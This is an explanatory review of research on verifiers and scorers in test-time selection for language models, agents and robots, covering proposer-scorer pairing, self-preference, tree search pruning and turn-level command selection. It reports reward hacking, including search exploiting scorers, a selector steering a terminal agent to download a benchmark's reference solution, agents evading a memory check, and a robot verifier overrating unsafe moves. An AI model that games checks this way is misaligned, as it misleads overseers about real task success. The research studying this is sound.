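*Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) varied both the proposer and the scorer on 28 hard programming problems. One proposer was the unmodified Qwen3-8B. The other was the same model after extra training for each problem, in which one copy wrote related practice problems with tests and a second copy learned to solve them. This training never used the original problem's tests.

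Each proposer submitted eight programs, and a filter accepted or rejected each one. The weakest filter accepted everything. Three others rejected about 25%, 50% or 75% of the wrong programs in a calibration sample, and the remaining three used real test suites. The score was the share of accepted programs that passed all public and private tests.

With the original proposer, the score fell steadily as the filter got weaker. With the trained proposer, it stayed roughly level, and with no filter, training raised the score by 35 percentage points. An experimenter who varied the filter with only the original proposer would conclude that the scorer decides the outcome, while results from only the trained proposer would suggest that the scorer hardly matters.

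Training helped only a little under strong filters, which could already pick out the original model's correct programs, but helped a lot under weak ones. The benefit also depended on the problem. On the nine problems that the original model solved in at most 10% of attempts, training made almost no difference. With the strictest filters, the trained model did slightly worse than the original, since those filters could find a rare correct program among the original model's samples.

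Two details complicate the comparison. The team calibrated the artificial filters on wrong programs from the original model. A filter that rejects half of those may reject a different share of the trained model's wrong programs, so its strength depends on which model it is paired with. The scoring rule also favoured the trained model under strict filters. If a filter rejected all eight programs, the original model scored zero, but the trained model could keep its score from an earlier stage of training.

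### A different model can make things worse

Verifiers are lenient towards models that resemble them, so an obvious remedy is to use a different model as the scorer. Shu (2026), in *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution*, tested this with majority voting. One model answered each mathematics problem seven times, and each answer counted as a vote for "correct" or "incorrect" according to the known solution. Shu then replaced one of the seven votes with an answer from a second model, marked in the same way. The test shows exactly where the second model helps or harms, but it isn't a usable system because it needs the solutions in advance.

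Replacing one vote can change the result only when the vote is 4–3. If three votes are correct, the replacement helps when it removes one of the four incorrect votes and the second model is right. If four are correct, it does harm when it removes one of those four and the second model is wrong. On close votes, the average change in accuracy is therefore

4/7 × [P(3 correct) × P(right | 3 correct) − P(4 correct) × P(wrong | 4 correct)].

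| | GPT-4o-mini answers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash verifies | DeepSeek-V4-Flash answers, GPT-4o-mini verifies |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single answer | 64.1% | 84.1% |
| Verifier's overall accuracy | 86.1% | 63.2% |
| Close votes | 59 of 570 | 51 of 380 |
| Close votes with a correct majority | 26 | 38 |
| Change on close votes | +24.2 points | −11.2 points |

The two models differed by the same amount in both arrangements. But swapping their roles also replaced a strong verifier with a weak one, and gave the weak one more correct majorities to overturn. Measured over all the votes, the changes are a gain of 2.5 points and a loss of 1.5.

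The loss almost disappears under ordinary voting, where the second model contributes its actual answer and the most common answer wins. The change is then −0.9 points, not statistically significant, while the strong verifier still gains 15.0 points on close votes. A weak model's wrong answer often matches no other answer, so it rarely wins. The experiment shows that using a different model's verdict can do harm, but not that it usually does.

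Even a verifier that matches the proposer's overall accuracy can make results worse. In a small programming experiment, GPT-4.1-mini was right about as often as the model it was checking (87% and 88%), but on close votes its accuracy fell to 36% and it lowered the result by 24.5 points. There were only 14 such votes, from nine problems, so the size of the loss is very uncertain. In another test, Shu added random errors to a strong verifier until its accuracy matched that of the voting model, and the verifier still gained 11.5 points. Equally accurate verifiers can therefore help or harm, depending on whether their errors are random or cluster on questions that are difficult for the proposer.

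### Self-preference and leniency towards one's own errors

A model that accepts its own wrong answers may do so because it prefers its own writing. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) reports that this *self-preference* is clearest when models judge the quality of free-form text, and found little or none in a task with checkable instructions. Poor judgement can also look like self-preference, because a model often can't judge answers well on the questions it gets wrong. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore repeated four earlier experiments with an added baseline for the quality of the judge's evaluations.

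*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models are more likely to accept their own errors than those of other models. Six models that answer questions about medical images each judged wrong answers from all six, without knowing which model had written them, for a total of 122,364 verdicts. The analysis adjusted for how lenient each verifier was overall and how often each proposer's errors were accepted overall. Every verifier was still more likely to accept its own errors, with odds of acceptance 2.32 to 8.53 times as high as for comparable errors from other models. A verifier that accepts half of other models' errors would therefore accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

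To test for general self-preference, Jin and colleagues ran a second experiment with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. Models favoured their own answers in both groups. The preference was on average 7.1 percentage points stronger for wrong answers, but the difference ranged from −7 points for Phi-4 to 26 for Gemma-4 and was about zero for two other models. Verifiers also accept most correct answers, which leaves less room for a preference to show in that group. The evidence that models are especially lenient towards their own errors, beyond general self-preference, is therefore weaker than the evidence that they accept their own errors more often.

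Even when models answered the same question again without seeing their first, wrong answer, 79% of the new answers repeated the mistake or were compatible with it. This suggests a shared blind spot more than a preference for familiar text.

A more specific check worked better, even though the same model performed every step. The model first turned the disagreement between two candidate answers into a narrow question about the image, such as where a feature lies. It then answered that question without seeing either candidate, and finally decided which candidate the observation supported. This reduced false acceptances to 39.5%, compared with 58.9% for the best alternative method, and slightly improved the balance between catching errors and keeping correct answers.

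### Errors that belong to the pair

Testing every proposer with every verifier can separate some causes of error. If one verifier accepts more wrong answers than the others, whichever proposer they come from, it is lenient. If one proposer's wrong answers get past every verifier, they are unusually convincing. Any remaining difference depends on the particular pairing.

In the simplest case, two models each accept 70% of their own wrong answers and 50% of the other's. Each scorer then accepts 60% of wrong answers on average, and each proposer's wrong answers are accepted 60% of the time on average, so these averages show no difference between the models in either role. But a developer who used one model in both roles could cut false acceptances from 70% to 50% by switching to the other model in either role, because the 20-point difference depends on the pairing rather than on the proposer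 or the scorer alone.

The grids measure unintentional mistakes, mostly by small or older models, in single answers to questions with known solutions. They don't show how the risk is divided between proposer and scorer when the proposer aims its output at a particular scorer, or when a strong model picks each action for a weaker agent or steers it through tree search. The results do imply that developers should remeasure a scorer's false acceptance rate after retraining or replacing either the proposer or the scorer.

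## Tree search: scoring unfinished work

The scorers in the pairing experiments rated finished answers, so their mistakes could change which answer a system accepted but not which answers the proposer wrote. In tree search, the scorer also rates partial answers, and the proposer continues only the ones that score well. A scoring mistake can therefore prevent the proposer from writing a good answer.

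### Expanding, scoring and pruning

*Beam search* works in rounds, as in this version that Yu, Li and Wang tested in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025):

1. The proposer writes K possible first steps.
2. The scorer rates them, and the system keeps the best b.
3. The proposer writes K/b possible next steps for each partial solution that remains, which makes K candidates again.
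4. The system repeats the scoring and pruning until the b remaining solutions are complete.

With K = 64 and b = 8, the system permanently discards 56 partial solutions in every round. With b = 1, the search is *greedy*. Traditional beam search ranks partial texts by the probability the language model assigns to them. Guided versions replace or supplement that probability with a learned score, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026).

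*Monte Carlo tree search*, which can return to earlier branches, follows promising ones to a partial solution, adds a step, lets the proposer finish the solution from there and scores the result. It then updates the average score of every branch on the path. A common rule, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues give in *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth* (2026), is to follow the branch with the highest value of

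average score + c × √(log N / (n + 1)),

where N counts visits to the parent, n counts visits to the branch, and c sets how much the search explores. With c = 1 and N = 20, a branch that averages 0.5 after four visits (1.27 in total) beats one that averages 0.7 after fifteen (1.13). Going back is easy while the work is only text, but an agent in a live environment often can't undo what it has done.

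Some step scorers estimate the chance that the proposer will reach a correct answer from the current point. Others judge whether the steps so far are correct. The two kinds of score can differ, for instance when a correct first step leads to a calculation that the proposer usually gets wrong.

### What pruning saves and what it loses

With an accurate step scorer, tree search can take far less computation than best-of-n. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, give the example of a model that writes random strings of the letters a, b and c, when the goal is a string without c. About one in 3,300 random 20-letter strings qualifies. A system that checks each letter as the model writes it needs an average of only 30 letters, including the rejected ones, to produce a string that qualifies. The advantage grows exponentially with the length of the string.

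Errors also accumulate with length. Suppose that each step has a 5% chance of discarding every good branch. The share of searches that still have a good branch after 20 steps is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.

For 90% of searches to survive 20 steps, the chance of losing every good branch at each step would have to be about 0.5%.

Suppose the same proposer solves the problem in 10% of independent attempts. Five attempts include a correct solution 41% of the time, and 16 attempts do so 81% of the time. A single tree search cannot exceed 36%, even if every surviving search ends in a correct answer. At that limit, it does better than four independent attempts but worse than five, provided the system can recognize a correct solution. A developer who later obtains a better scorer could also rescore the 16 saved answers, but not the pruned solutions, because they were never finished.

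The calculation assumes that every problem carries the same risk. If the 5% average comes from a quarter of the problems, each with a 20% risk per step, about 75% of searches survive. Nearly all the failures then occur in that quarter, and repeating the search on those problems helps little.

### The first comparisons, in 2024

*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) kept one proposer, CodeLlama-13B, and varied the scorer and the selection method. The model wrote database queries and short mathematics programs. To control the scorer's accuracy, the researchers started with scores based on the known answers and inverted a chosen share of them at random. When up to 80% of the scores were right, tree search did worse than reranking finished programs. It overtook reranking at about 90%, but took at least 10 to 20 times as long.

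The team also tested real scorers. The table shows the share of correct queries on Spider, a collection of database questions. A single answer without selection was correct 62.3% of the time.

| Scorer | Reranking | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B, trained to judge queries | 61.5% | 56.0% |
| The same model, also shown what each query returned | 70.3% | 67.5% |
| Simulated perfect scorer | 71.0% | 76.2% |

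Tree search achieved a statistically significant gain over reranking only with the perfect scorer. With the scorer in the second row, reranking correctly answered 28 questions that tree search did not. In 17 of these cases, the scorer had rated a wrong program above a correct one. The search often committed to an overrated partial program and hardly explored anything else.

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared search methods on 500 competition mathematics problems, using Google's PaLM 2 as the proposer and up to 256 solutions per problem. Beam search was clearly better than best-of-n when both produced only a few solutions, but often fell behind when they produced more. On easy problems, beam search got worse as the number of solutions grew, while best-of-n did not. Beam search stayed ahead on moderately hard problems, and no method helped much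 on the hardest ones.

Some of the losses came from the search exploiting the scorer. It found solutions that the scorer overrated, some ending in repetitive steps with little content and others only one or two steps long. A variant that looked several steps ahead before scoring generally did worse for the same amount of computation, which Snell and colleagues attribute to stronger exploitation of the scorer. The match between scorer and proposer also mattered. Their first scorer was trained on human judgements of GPT-4's solutions, and even best-of-n could easily exploit it when PaLM 2 was the proposer.

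### When plain sampling overtakes guided search

Yu and colleagues measured where guided search falls behind independent sampling. They used Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B as proposers on problems from the GSM8K and MATH benchmarks. One scorer estimated the chance of reaching a correct answer, and the other judged whether each step was correct. They compared beam search with independent sampling at equal numbers of finished solutions and measured *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution was correct.

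With one solution per problem, guided search beat plain sampling, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. But search guided by the step-correctness scorer had fallen behind on GSM8K by the time each problem had 16 solutions, and search guided by the other scorer fell behind on MATH with only four. The table shows both gaps at 32 solutions.

| Scorer | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates the chance of a correct answer | about 10 points | about 20 points |
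| Judges whether each step is correct | about 5 points | nearly 30 points |

Plain sampling outperformed beam search and used less computation, because beam search generated eight candidate steps for each one it could keep. An analysis of failed searches with the first scorer found that 77% to 89% had produced usable partial solutions and then discarded all of them, while the remaining failures were due to the proposer.

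Drawing candidates as in soft best-of-n worked better than always keeping the top-ranked ones. On MATH, the largest improvement came from the softest setting, which kept at least one usable candidate 6.1 percentage points more often than strict ranking. If scores lie between 0 and 1, that setting makes the highest-scored candidate only about 1.1 times as likely to be drawn as the lowest-scored, so an almost random choice kept a usable candidate more often than the scorer's ranking did.

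Coverage overstates how well plain sampling would work in practice, because a real system still has to find the correct solution among the 32. This may partly explain why Yu and colleagues found the largest deficits on hard problems, while Snell and colleagues, who measured the accuracy of the final choice, found that search helped on moderately hard ones.

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) also compared final choices, with the same proposer and scorer throughout. Averaged over 23 sets of mathematics problems, best-of-8 was right 72.7% of the time, the best beam search 71.9% and Monte Carlo tree search 71.2%. These differences were not statistically significant, but the tree searches generated much more text. Best-first search, which always extends the highest-scoring partial solution and stops at the first complete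 one, was right only 46.0% of the time.

The step scores were least reliable early in a solution. Their correlation with final correctness was about 0.5 near the end and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Monte Carlo tree search had the best average rank among the tree searches, probably because this version used only the scores of finished solutions.

### Why noise does more harm with a weak proposer

*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyses how a noisy scorer misleads the search. A partial solution is *viable* if it can still lead to the correct answer. In this analysis, the score is the true value plus a limited bias and independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ.

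Suppose a step has V viable candidates and D dead ends, and let Γ be the largest lead that any viable candidate has over any dead end before noise. For every cutoff λ, the probability that greedy search picks a dead end is at least

Φ(λ/σ)^V × [1 − Φ((Γ + λ)/σ)^D],

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The first factor is the chance that no viable candidate receives noise above λ. The second is the chance that at least one dead end receives noise above Γ + λ, which is enough to overtake them all.

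A weak proposer lowers V and raises D, so fewer viable candidates and more dead ends could get a lucky score. The table gives exact probabilities for a simple case with 16 candidates, in which every viable candidate leads every dead end by 2σ.

| Viable candidates | Candidates kept | Chance of losing every viable one | Searches that survive 20 such steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 16 | 1 | 1.1% | 80% |
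| 1 of 16 | 1 | 41% | 0.003% |
| 1 of 16 | 4 | 11% | 9% |

The scorer is equally noisy in all three rows. Replacing the strong proposer with the weak one makes failure at a single step about 36 times as likely. A wider beam helps because the search fails only if four dead ends, instead of one, outscore the viable candidate, but over 20 steps the risk is still large. Drawing more candidates per step makes a viable candidate more likely but also adds dead ends that could receive a lucky score.

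The theorem assumes independent noise, but a real scorer may overrate a whole family of similar solutions. A wider beam then offers less protection, because all the places can go to members of that family. Joo and Klabjan therefore choose the m partial solutions that maximize

sum of scores − B × √(sum of similarities over all pairs),

where the pairs include each solution with itself, similarity runs from 0 to 1, and B reflects how wrong the scorer might be. For four unrelated solutions the square root is 2, and for four identical ones it is 4. If the scorer makes similar errors on similar solutions, within a limit set by B, the penalty equals the largest possible total error. The method, called *maximin search*, thus picks the set with the best worst case.

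On 500 MATH problems, with the same proposer and scorer, this rule raised the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini from 66.4% with ordinary guided beam search to 70.2%. Best-of-64 reached 65.8%. Across two proposers and two budgets, the relative gains over beam search on MATH ranged from 1% to 6%. The paper's headline gain of 17–35% is an average that also includes two competition exams of 30 problems each, where solving a few more problems produces a large relative gain.

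### Letting the search go back

Backtracking lets the system recover from an early score that was wrongly low. In one example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the score always arrives a step late, so it gives no information about which step to add next. It is useless to a search that only adds steps, but a search that can also delete them can use it to detect that the previous step was bad. Their method adds or deletes steps at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores and the proposer. In the long run, how often it produces each finished text depends on the proposer and the final score, even if the intermediate scores are somewhat wrong. The method corrects for these errors, but an exploit that the final scorer overrates keeps its advantage.

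Xu and colleagues combine backtracking with a limit on how many partial solutions the search keeps at each depth, so that the search doesn't spend its whole budget on first steps. Whenever the search completes a solution, it deletes the remaining branches that share the same beginning, which forces it to try something different. With Qwen3-14B as both proposer and scorer, the full method solved 45.7% of problems on average, compared with 40.7% for beam search and 38.8% for best-of-16, and generated less text than either. The limit and backtracking alone solved 41.7%, so most of the improvement over beam search came from the added variety, which maximin search also promotes.

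The same paper compares the effects of changing the search method and changing the scorer. Llama-3.1-8B was the proposer throughout, and the scorer was either a trained process reward model or Llama itself. The figures are averages over three mathematics benchmarks and one programming benchmark.

| Selection method | Trained scorer | Llama as its own scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 39.6% | 39.6% |
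| Best-of-16 | 54.3% | 40.2% |
| Beam search | 56.9% | 42.5% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 56.1% | 42.1% |
| Width-limited search with backtracking | 62.4% | 45.1% |

Replacing the trained scorer lowered every method's performance by 14 to 17 percentage points, while the best and worst of the four selection methods differed by at most 8 points. The methods ranked in the same order, so better search still helped with a poor scorer, but it made up for only a small part of the loss.

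### Where tree search works well

Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search both beat best-of-16 in Xu and colleagues' comparison, but neither beat best-of-8 in Cinquin and colleagues' comparison. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) found that the best method depends heavily on the proposer, the scorer and the difficulty of the problem. With a suitable method for each case, a one-billion-parameter model outperformed a 405-billion-parameter model on MATH problems.

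According to Wei and colleagues, tree search is most useful when the system can reliably check finished solutions, as with numerical answers or programs with good tests. They report typical gains of 10–40% in such areas, measured against a single answer rather than best-of-n. They advise against tree search when the task is easy, when scores are only weakly related to correctness, or when scoring uses most of the computation.

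The quality of the check also affects how a search should rate its branches. Wei and colleagues recommend rating a branch by its best score when a dependable test gives a pass or fail result, because one success is enough. For noisier scores, they recommend the average score, which is less exposed to the winner's curse.

Formal proof search comes closest to ideal conditions. In a proof language such as Lean, a small program checks every step, so a misleading step score can waste time or cause the search to miss a proof, but it can't make an invalid proof pass. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which combines tree search with a learned estimate of how promising each partial proof is, was part of the system that reached silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

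Even with an exact checker, tree search doesn't always beat a simpler agent. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, had models write programs along with Lean proofs that the programs met their specifications. GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of 423 tasks when working in a single continuous attempt with up to 50 model calls. A tree search that branched between whole working sessions solved more of the moderately difficult tasks and used less text, but the continuous attempt did better on the hardest ones. The checker guarantees only that a program meets its written specification, so a proposer could still exploit a specification that omits something the developers wanted.

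## Agents that choose each action from several candidates

In turn-level selection, a selector picks one of n proposed commands at each turn, and the system executes only that one. This lets an agent compare alternatives even when it can't return to an earlier state. The selector serves as both the scorer and the selection rule.

The selector has to judge each command by its likely effect, because none of the candidates has run yet. A dangerous command therefore does no damage if the selector rejects it. But a badly chosen command changes the environment, which changes everything the proposer writes afterwards.

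Bhandari and colleagues work out when this method beats the proposer alone. Give each candidate a value, the chance that the proposer would complete the task after that action if it continued without a selector. Let g be the average lead of the best of n candidates over a single draw, and let ε be the average value lost because the selector doesn't always pick the best. For a limited number of turns, and without discounting later rewards, their result becomes

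change in success rate = sum over turns of the average of (g − ε),

where the average covers the situations that the agent reaches with selection. If g is 0.6 percentage points and ε is 0.4 at each of 34 turns, the success rate rises by 6.8 points. If the two values are swapped, it falls by 6.8. "Success" here means passing the final check. If that check accepts a shortcut, the formula counts a step towards the shortcut as an improvement.

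### Choosing among finished attempts

A selector that compares finished attempts can look at results instead of predicting them. However, comparing every pair in a round-robin takes many comparisons when the pool is large, such as 190 for 20 attempts. Kwok and colleagues reduce this number with a tournament. They first arrange the attempts in a random ring and compare neighbours, so that each attempt appears once in first position and once in second, which cancels out any bias toward either position. They then compare every other attempt only with the leaders, called "pivots". On Terminal-Bench V2, a tournament with one pivot used a fifth of the comparisons of a full round-robin. It reached 65.8% accuracy, compared with 67.4% for the round-robin and 52.6% for a single attempt.

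In the main experiment, with five attempts by GPT-5.5 per task, selection raised accuracy from 83.1% to 86.5%. Always choosing the best attempt would have raised it to 92.1%. On SWE-bench Verified, where the selector chose among one attempt from each of three models, accuracy rose from 76.1% to 78.2%, compared with 84.4% for perfect selection. The selector therefore achieved 38% of the possible gain in the main experiment and 25% on SWE-bench Verified.

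Their verifier reads only the record of an attempt. The verifier in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead runs checks on the finished work. One model call derives the acceptance criteria from the task alone, so that the agent's account can't narrow the goal to "the provided tests pass". Other calls design checks, run them in a reconstruction of the final environment and review the evidence. Fixed rules then turn the evidence into a verdict, and a check that crashes never counts as a pass.

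The team compared the two approaches on the same five attempts at each of 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1. Both used GPT-5.6 Luna. The choice mattered on only 36 tasks, because on each of the others the five attempts were either all correct or all wrong. The new method succeeded on 30 of the 36 and Kwok and colleagues' method on 24. Ties may explain some of the gap, because the team counted a task as a success if any of the attempts tied for first was correct, and a coarse scale of verdicts probably produces more ties than a numerical score. The checks also take tens of minutes for an attempt that took about three minutes to generate.

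In two of the six misses, the verifier approved a wrong attempt after comparing it with data the agent itself had produced. In two others, it rejected the only correct attempt because it read a clause of the task too literally. It couldn't run the decisive checks in the remaining two.

The checks also exposed a faulty program that the benchmark had accepted. The task was to write fast code that finds a matrix's dominant eigenvalue and its eigenvector. The benchmark tested correctness on a single random matrix of each size, but the verifier tried 4,083 inputs and found a 2×2 matrix for which the program returned a wrong eigenvector. The paper calls this reward hacking, although it looks more like an ordinary numerical mistake. A selector that relied on the benchmark's tests would not have rejected the program as incorrect.

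A learned model can also replace the tests, as in *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026), which trained one to predict test results without running any code. Using it to choose among eight attempts raised the success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 55.0% to 68.2%. However, according to the paper, the model's input includes the hidden tests and a reference fix, which a developer facing a new bug would not have.

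### A stronger model picks each command

Bhandari and colleagues tested turn-level selection on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Qwen3.6-35B and the larger K2-Horizon-375B proposed candidate commands, and Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash selected among them. On its own, Kimi-K3 solves about 88% of the tasks. The paper gives both 82% and 90% as the figure for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. At each turn, the selector received the task, the history and the candidates, but not the proposer's reasoning. It was instructed to pick the command most likely to make genuine progress, and to avoid repeating failed commands or submitting too early.

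The table shows the share of 356 attempts (four per task) that passed in each setting.

| Proposer | No selection | Kimi-K3, n = 4 | DeepSeek, n = 4 | Kimi-K3, n = 8 | DeepSeek, n = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon-375B | 73.3% | 78.1% | 77.8% | 77.2% | 76.1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 47.5% | 53.1% | 52.5% | 58.1% | 52.2% |

Selection helped in every setting, but eight candidates were better than four only for Qwen with Kimi-K3. Attempts took 40–50% fewer turns, but the number of generated tokens rose to 3.6–8.7 times the baseline. No combination did as well as the selector apparently could by doing the task itself.

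Compared with random picks from the same candidates, the selectors chose more commands that edited files, ran tests or installed packages, and fewer that only read files. For K2-Horizon, the gain came mainly from fewer crashes and fewer attempts that ran out of space for their history, and the share of wrong submissions hardly changed. For Qwen, wrong submissions fell from 44.9% of attempts to 34.6% with eight candidates.

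A selector that prefers visible progress can choose a worse action. In a task that involved merging user data, Qwen passed all four times without a selector. When Kimi-K3 selected from eight candidates, it chose a command whose script used the wrong field names, because the command also ran the script. It rejected five candidates that used the right names but didn't run anything. The agent then tested its report against the same wrong names, and Kimi-K3 accepted the submission because that test had passed.

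All the selectors in this study were stronger than the proposers. Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) also tested a weaker selector in *Mid-Harness*. They kept TMAX-9B, a small model trained for command-line work, as the proposer and changed only the selector.

| Selector, with eight candidates per turn | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (one candidate) | 50.0% |
| TMAX-9B, seeing all candidates at once | 51.0% |
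| TMAX-9B, comparing them in pairs | 54.8% |
| TMAX-9B trained on GPT-5.6 Sol's comparisons, in pairs | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, seeing all candidates at once | 68.0% |

The proposer often wrote better commands than the ones it would otherwise have executed, but it was poor at identifying them. When the selector saw all candidates at once, replacing TMAX-9B with GPT-5.6 Sol raised success by 17 points. Going from four candidates to eight added only 1.7 points with the weak selector and 3.4 with the strong one. About two thirds of the trained selector's clear mistakes concerned what a command would do or whether it could run at all. A selector that chooses among finished attempts can often read this from the record. These figures measure success, so they don't show whether a weak selector also selects more exploits.

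The two kinds of selection can be combined. Kang and colleagues used turn-level selection along with one restart, in which the agent was guided by a summary of its previous run. This performed better than choosing among seven finished attempts, and its estimated cost was less than half as much.

*Agent-Editing World Model* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the judging model rewrite a command it rates as unproductive. On six benchmarks, this did better than choosing among three candidates, either at each turn or after the attempts had finished. But a judge that rewrites commands is also a proposer, and it could introduce exploits that the original proposer never writes.

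### Did selection encourage cheating?

Selecting for progress might favour shortcuts, so Bhandari and colleagues checked all 2,300 passing attempts for cheating. Their judge was a version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash working as an agent, which could search the full record of each attempt, the tests and the reference solution. It counted tampering with the tests, copying the reference solution and fetching the answer from the internet as cheating, but allowed ordinary downloads such as software packages.

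The judge flagged 17 attempts, 4 of 430 without selection (0.9%) and 13 of 1,870 with selection (0.7%). The rate did not rise with the number of candidates, as nine of those 13 attempts used four candidates and four used eight. In three of the 17, the agent avoided a crash by ending the program before the faulty code could run, and the benchmark's memory check didn't detect this.

If every turn carries the same chance of a shortcut, the four baseline cases imply that this chance is about 0.014%. At that rate, about 57 of the 1,870 attempts would have contained a shortcut if the selectors had picked one whenever it appeared, and about 10 if they had favored neither shortcuts nor honest commands, allowing for the shorter length of attempts with selection. The 13 observed cases are much closer to the second figure. But four baseline cases are a weak basis for this estimate, and the data would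 also fit a selector that cut the rate of cheating to a quarter or doubled it.

In one of the 13 cases, the selector itself steered the agent towards the answer. The task, mteb-retrieve, was to find the document that ranked fifth in similarity to a query. At turn 21, the selector picked a command that tried to reach the benchmark's public code repository, reasoning that the source code probably defined the expected answer. Over the following turns, it chose commands that downloaded the repository and read the reference solution. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that a selector which rates only progress can favour such shortcuts when a task is ambiguous. Turn-level selection raises the risk most when the selector supports every step of an exploit that takes several turns, as it did here.

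The check left out failed attempts, so it missed any agent that cheated and still got the wrong answer. The judge was also closely related to one of the selectors and may have overlooked the same tricks as that selector. In a separate review, the same judge checked 360 attempts at harder tasks, including failures, for risky actions taken without approval. With selection, the frequency of these actions rose from 3% to about 4% for K2-Horizon and fell from 10% to about 3% for Qwen, but neither change was statistically significant.

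### A robot with a faulty verifier

Robots can choose their movements in the same way. In *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026), a trained verifier gives several yes-or-no verdicts on each candidate action, and the system executes the action with the highest average. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when such a verifier makes mistakes. The proposer was π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. It attempted each of 60 simulated tasks ten times, under safety rules such as not touching an obstacle or a person's hand.

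At each decision, the model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements. The verifier simulated the next five control steps of each candidate and gave it a safety score and a progress score, weighted equally. The robot then executed the five steps of the best candidate and chose again, up to 40 times per episode.

The researchers left the robot's model and environment unchanged and added errors only to the verifier's simulation. One version added random errors to the predicted positions of objects, typically about 10 cm along each axis. In the other two, the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. A perfect verifier used the same scoring rule with an accurate simulation. A "safe completion" is an episode in which the robot finishes the task without breaking a rule.

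| Verifier | Candidates | Safe completions | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Perfect | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Wrong object positions | 75 | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Arm responds too weakly | 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 75 | 47.8% | 9.5% |
| Average of the three faulty verifiers | 75 | 47.0% | 9.1% |

On average, selection with a faulty verifier was slightly better than no selection. It achieved about half of the perfect verifier's gain in safe completions but only a fifth of its reduction in violations, so the verifier's errors reduced the safety benefit more than the benefit to task success.

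On some tasks, adding candidates did harm.

| Task and verifier error | Candidates | Safe completions | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working near people, hardest level; arm too strong | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% |
| Avoiding obstacles, easiest level; arm too strong | 30 → 50 | 34% → 14% | 4% → 16% |
| Handing over a soda can; wrong positions | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% | 0% → 0% |
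| Placing a banana; arm too weak | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% | 40% → 80% |
| Placing a frying pan; wrong positions | 5 → 75 | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

The team picked these examples after seeing the results. Each percentage in the first two rows comes from 50 episodes and each of the others from only ten, so some of the declines may be due to chance. With 18 repetitions per task, the decline near people persisted (77% to 64%), but the one with obstacles was weaker.

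The frying pan task is the clearest case of reward hacking. As candidates were added, the average predicted score of the chosen movements rose from 0.119 to 0.196, while their score in the accurate simulation fell from 0.004 to −0.001. For the tasks near people and with obstacles, the predicted score also fell between 30 and 75 candidates, so the cause of the harm there is less certain.

### Unsafe choices that look safe

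A robot can choose an unsafe movement for two reasons. The verifier may predict the violation but give the movement such a high progress score that the robot still chooses it. This can happen even with a perfect verifier, and weighting safety and progress differently would prevent it. Or the verifier may fail to predict a violation, which Khattar and colleagues call a *missed unsafe choice*. No rule that relies on the verifier's predictions can filter out such choices.

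To isolate the unsafe choices that the verifier missed, the team applied a stricter rule to saved decisions from 40 of the tasks, using the verifier with wrong object positions. The rule discarded every candidate with a predicted violation and picked the one with the most progress from the rest, like a safety filter applied before ranking in a language model. It picked an unsafe movement 95 times when given the first five candidates at each decision, and 161 times when given all 75. A larger pool contains more unsafe movements that look safe, and the rule picks one whenever it has the highest progress score.

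Some or all of the 66 additional unsafe choices may instead come from situations in which the smaller pool offered nothing that looked safe. With five candidates, the filter rejected all of them at 268 decisions, which the team left out of the count. With 75 candidates, this never happened. The additional unsafe choices would still be a problem, because the robot would be acting on a mistaken prediction when it could have stopped. The team did not test whether stopping would have been safe.

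Under the ordinary rule, which always picks a movement, missed unsafe choices also rose with the other two verifiers, from 17 to 50 when the simulated arm was too weak and from 16 to 42 when it was too strong. Since the overall violation rate still fell slightly, selection presumably prevented more of the violations that the verifiers did predict.

### Softer selection and new weights

Khattar and colleagues tried soft best-of-n with 75 candidates and four settings for its strength. When the simulated arm was too weak, the best setting raised safe completions from 48.7% to 53.0% and lowered violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. When the arm was too strong, safe completions rose from 47.8% to 52.2% and violations fell from 9.5% to 7.2%. When the object positions were wrong, both measures improved by only about one and a half points. Each figure comes from 600 episodes, so chance could produce differences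 of five or six points in safe completions. Reporting the best of four settings also tends to overstate the improvement.

The team also recalibrated the verifier by fitting new weights for safety and progress to saved decisions with accurate scores. In the tasks near people, when the arm was too strong, this produced 43 safe completions out of 50, compared with 34 for soft selection under the original weights, and reduced episodes with violations from six to two. Results across all the evaluation tasks were mixed.

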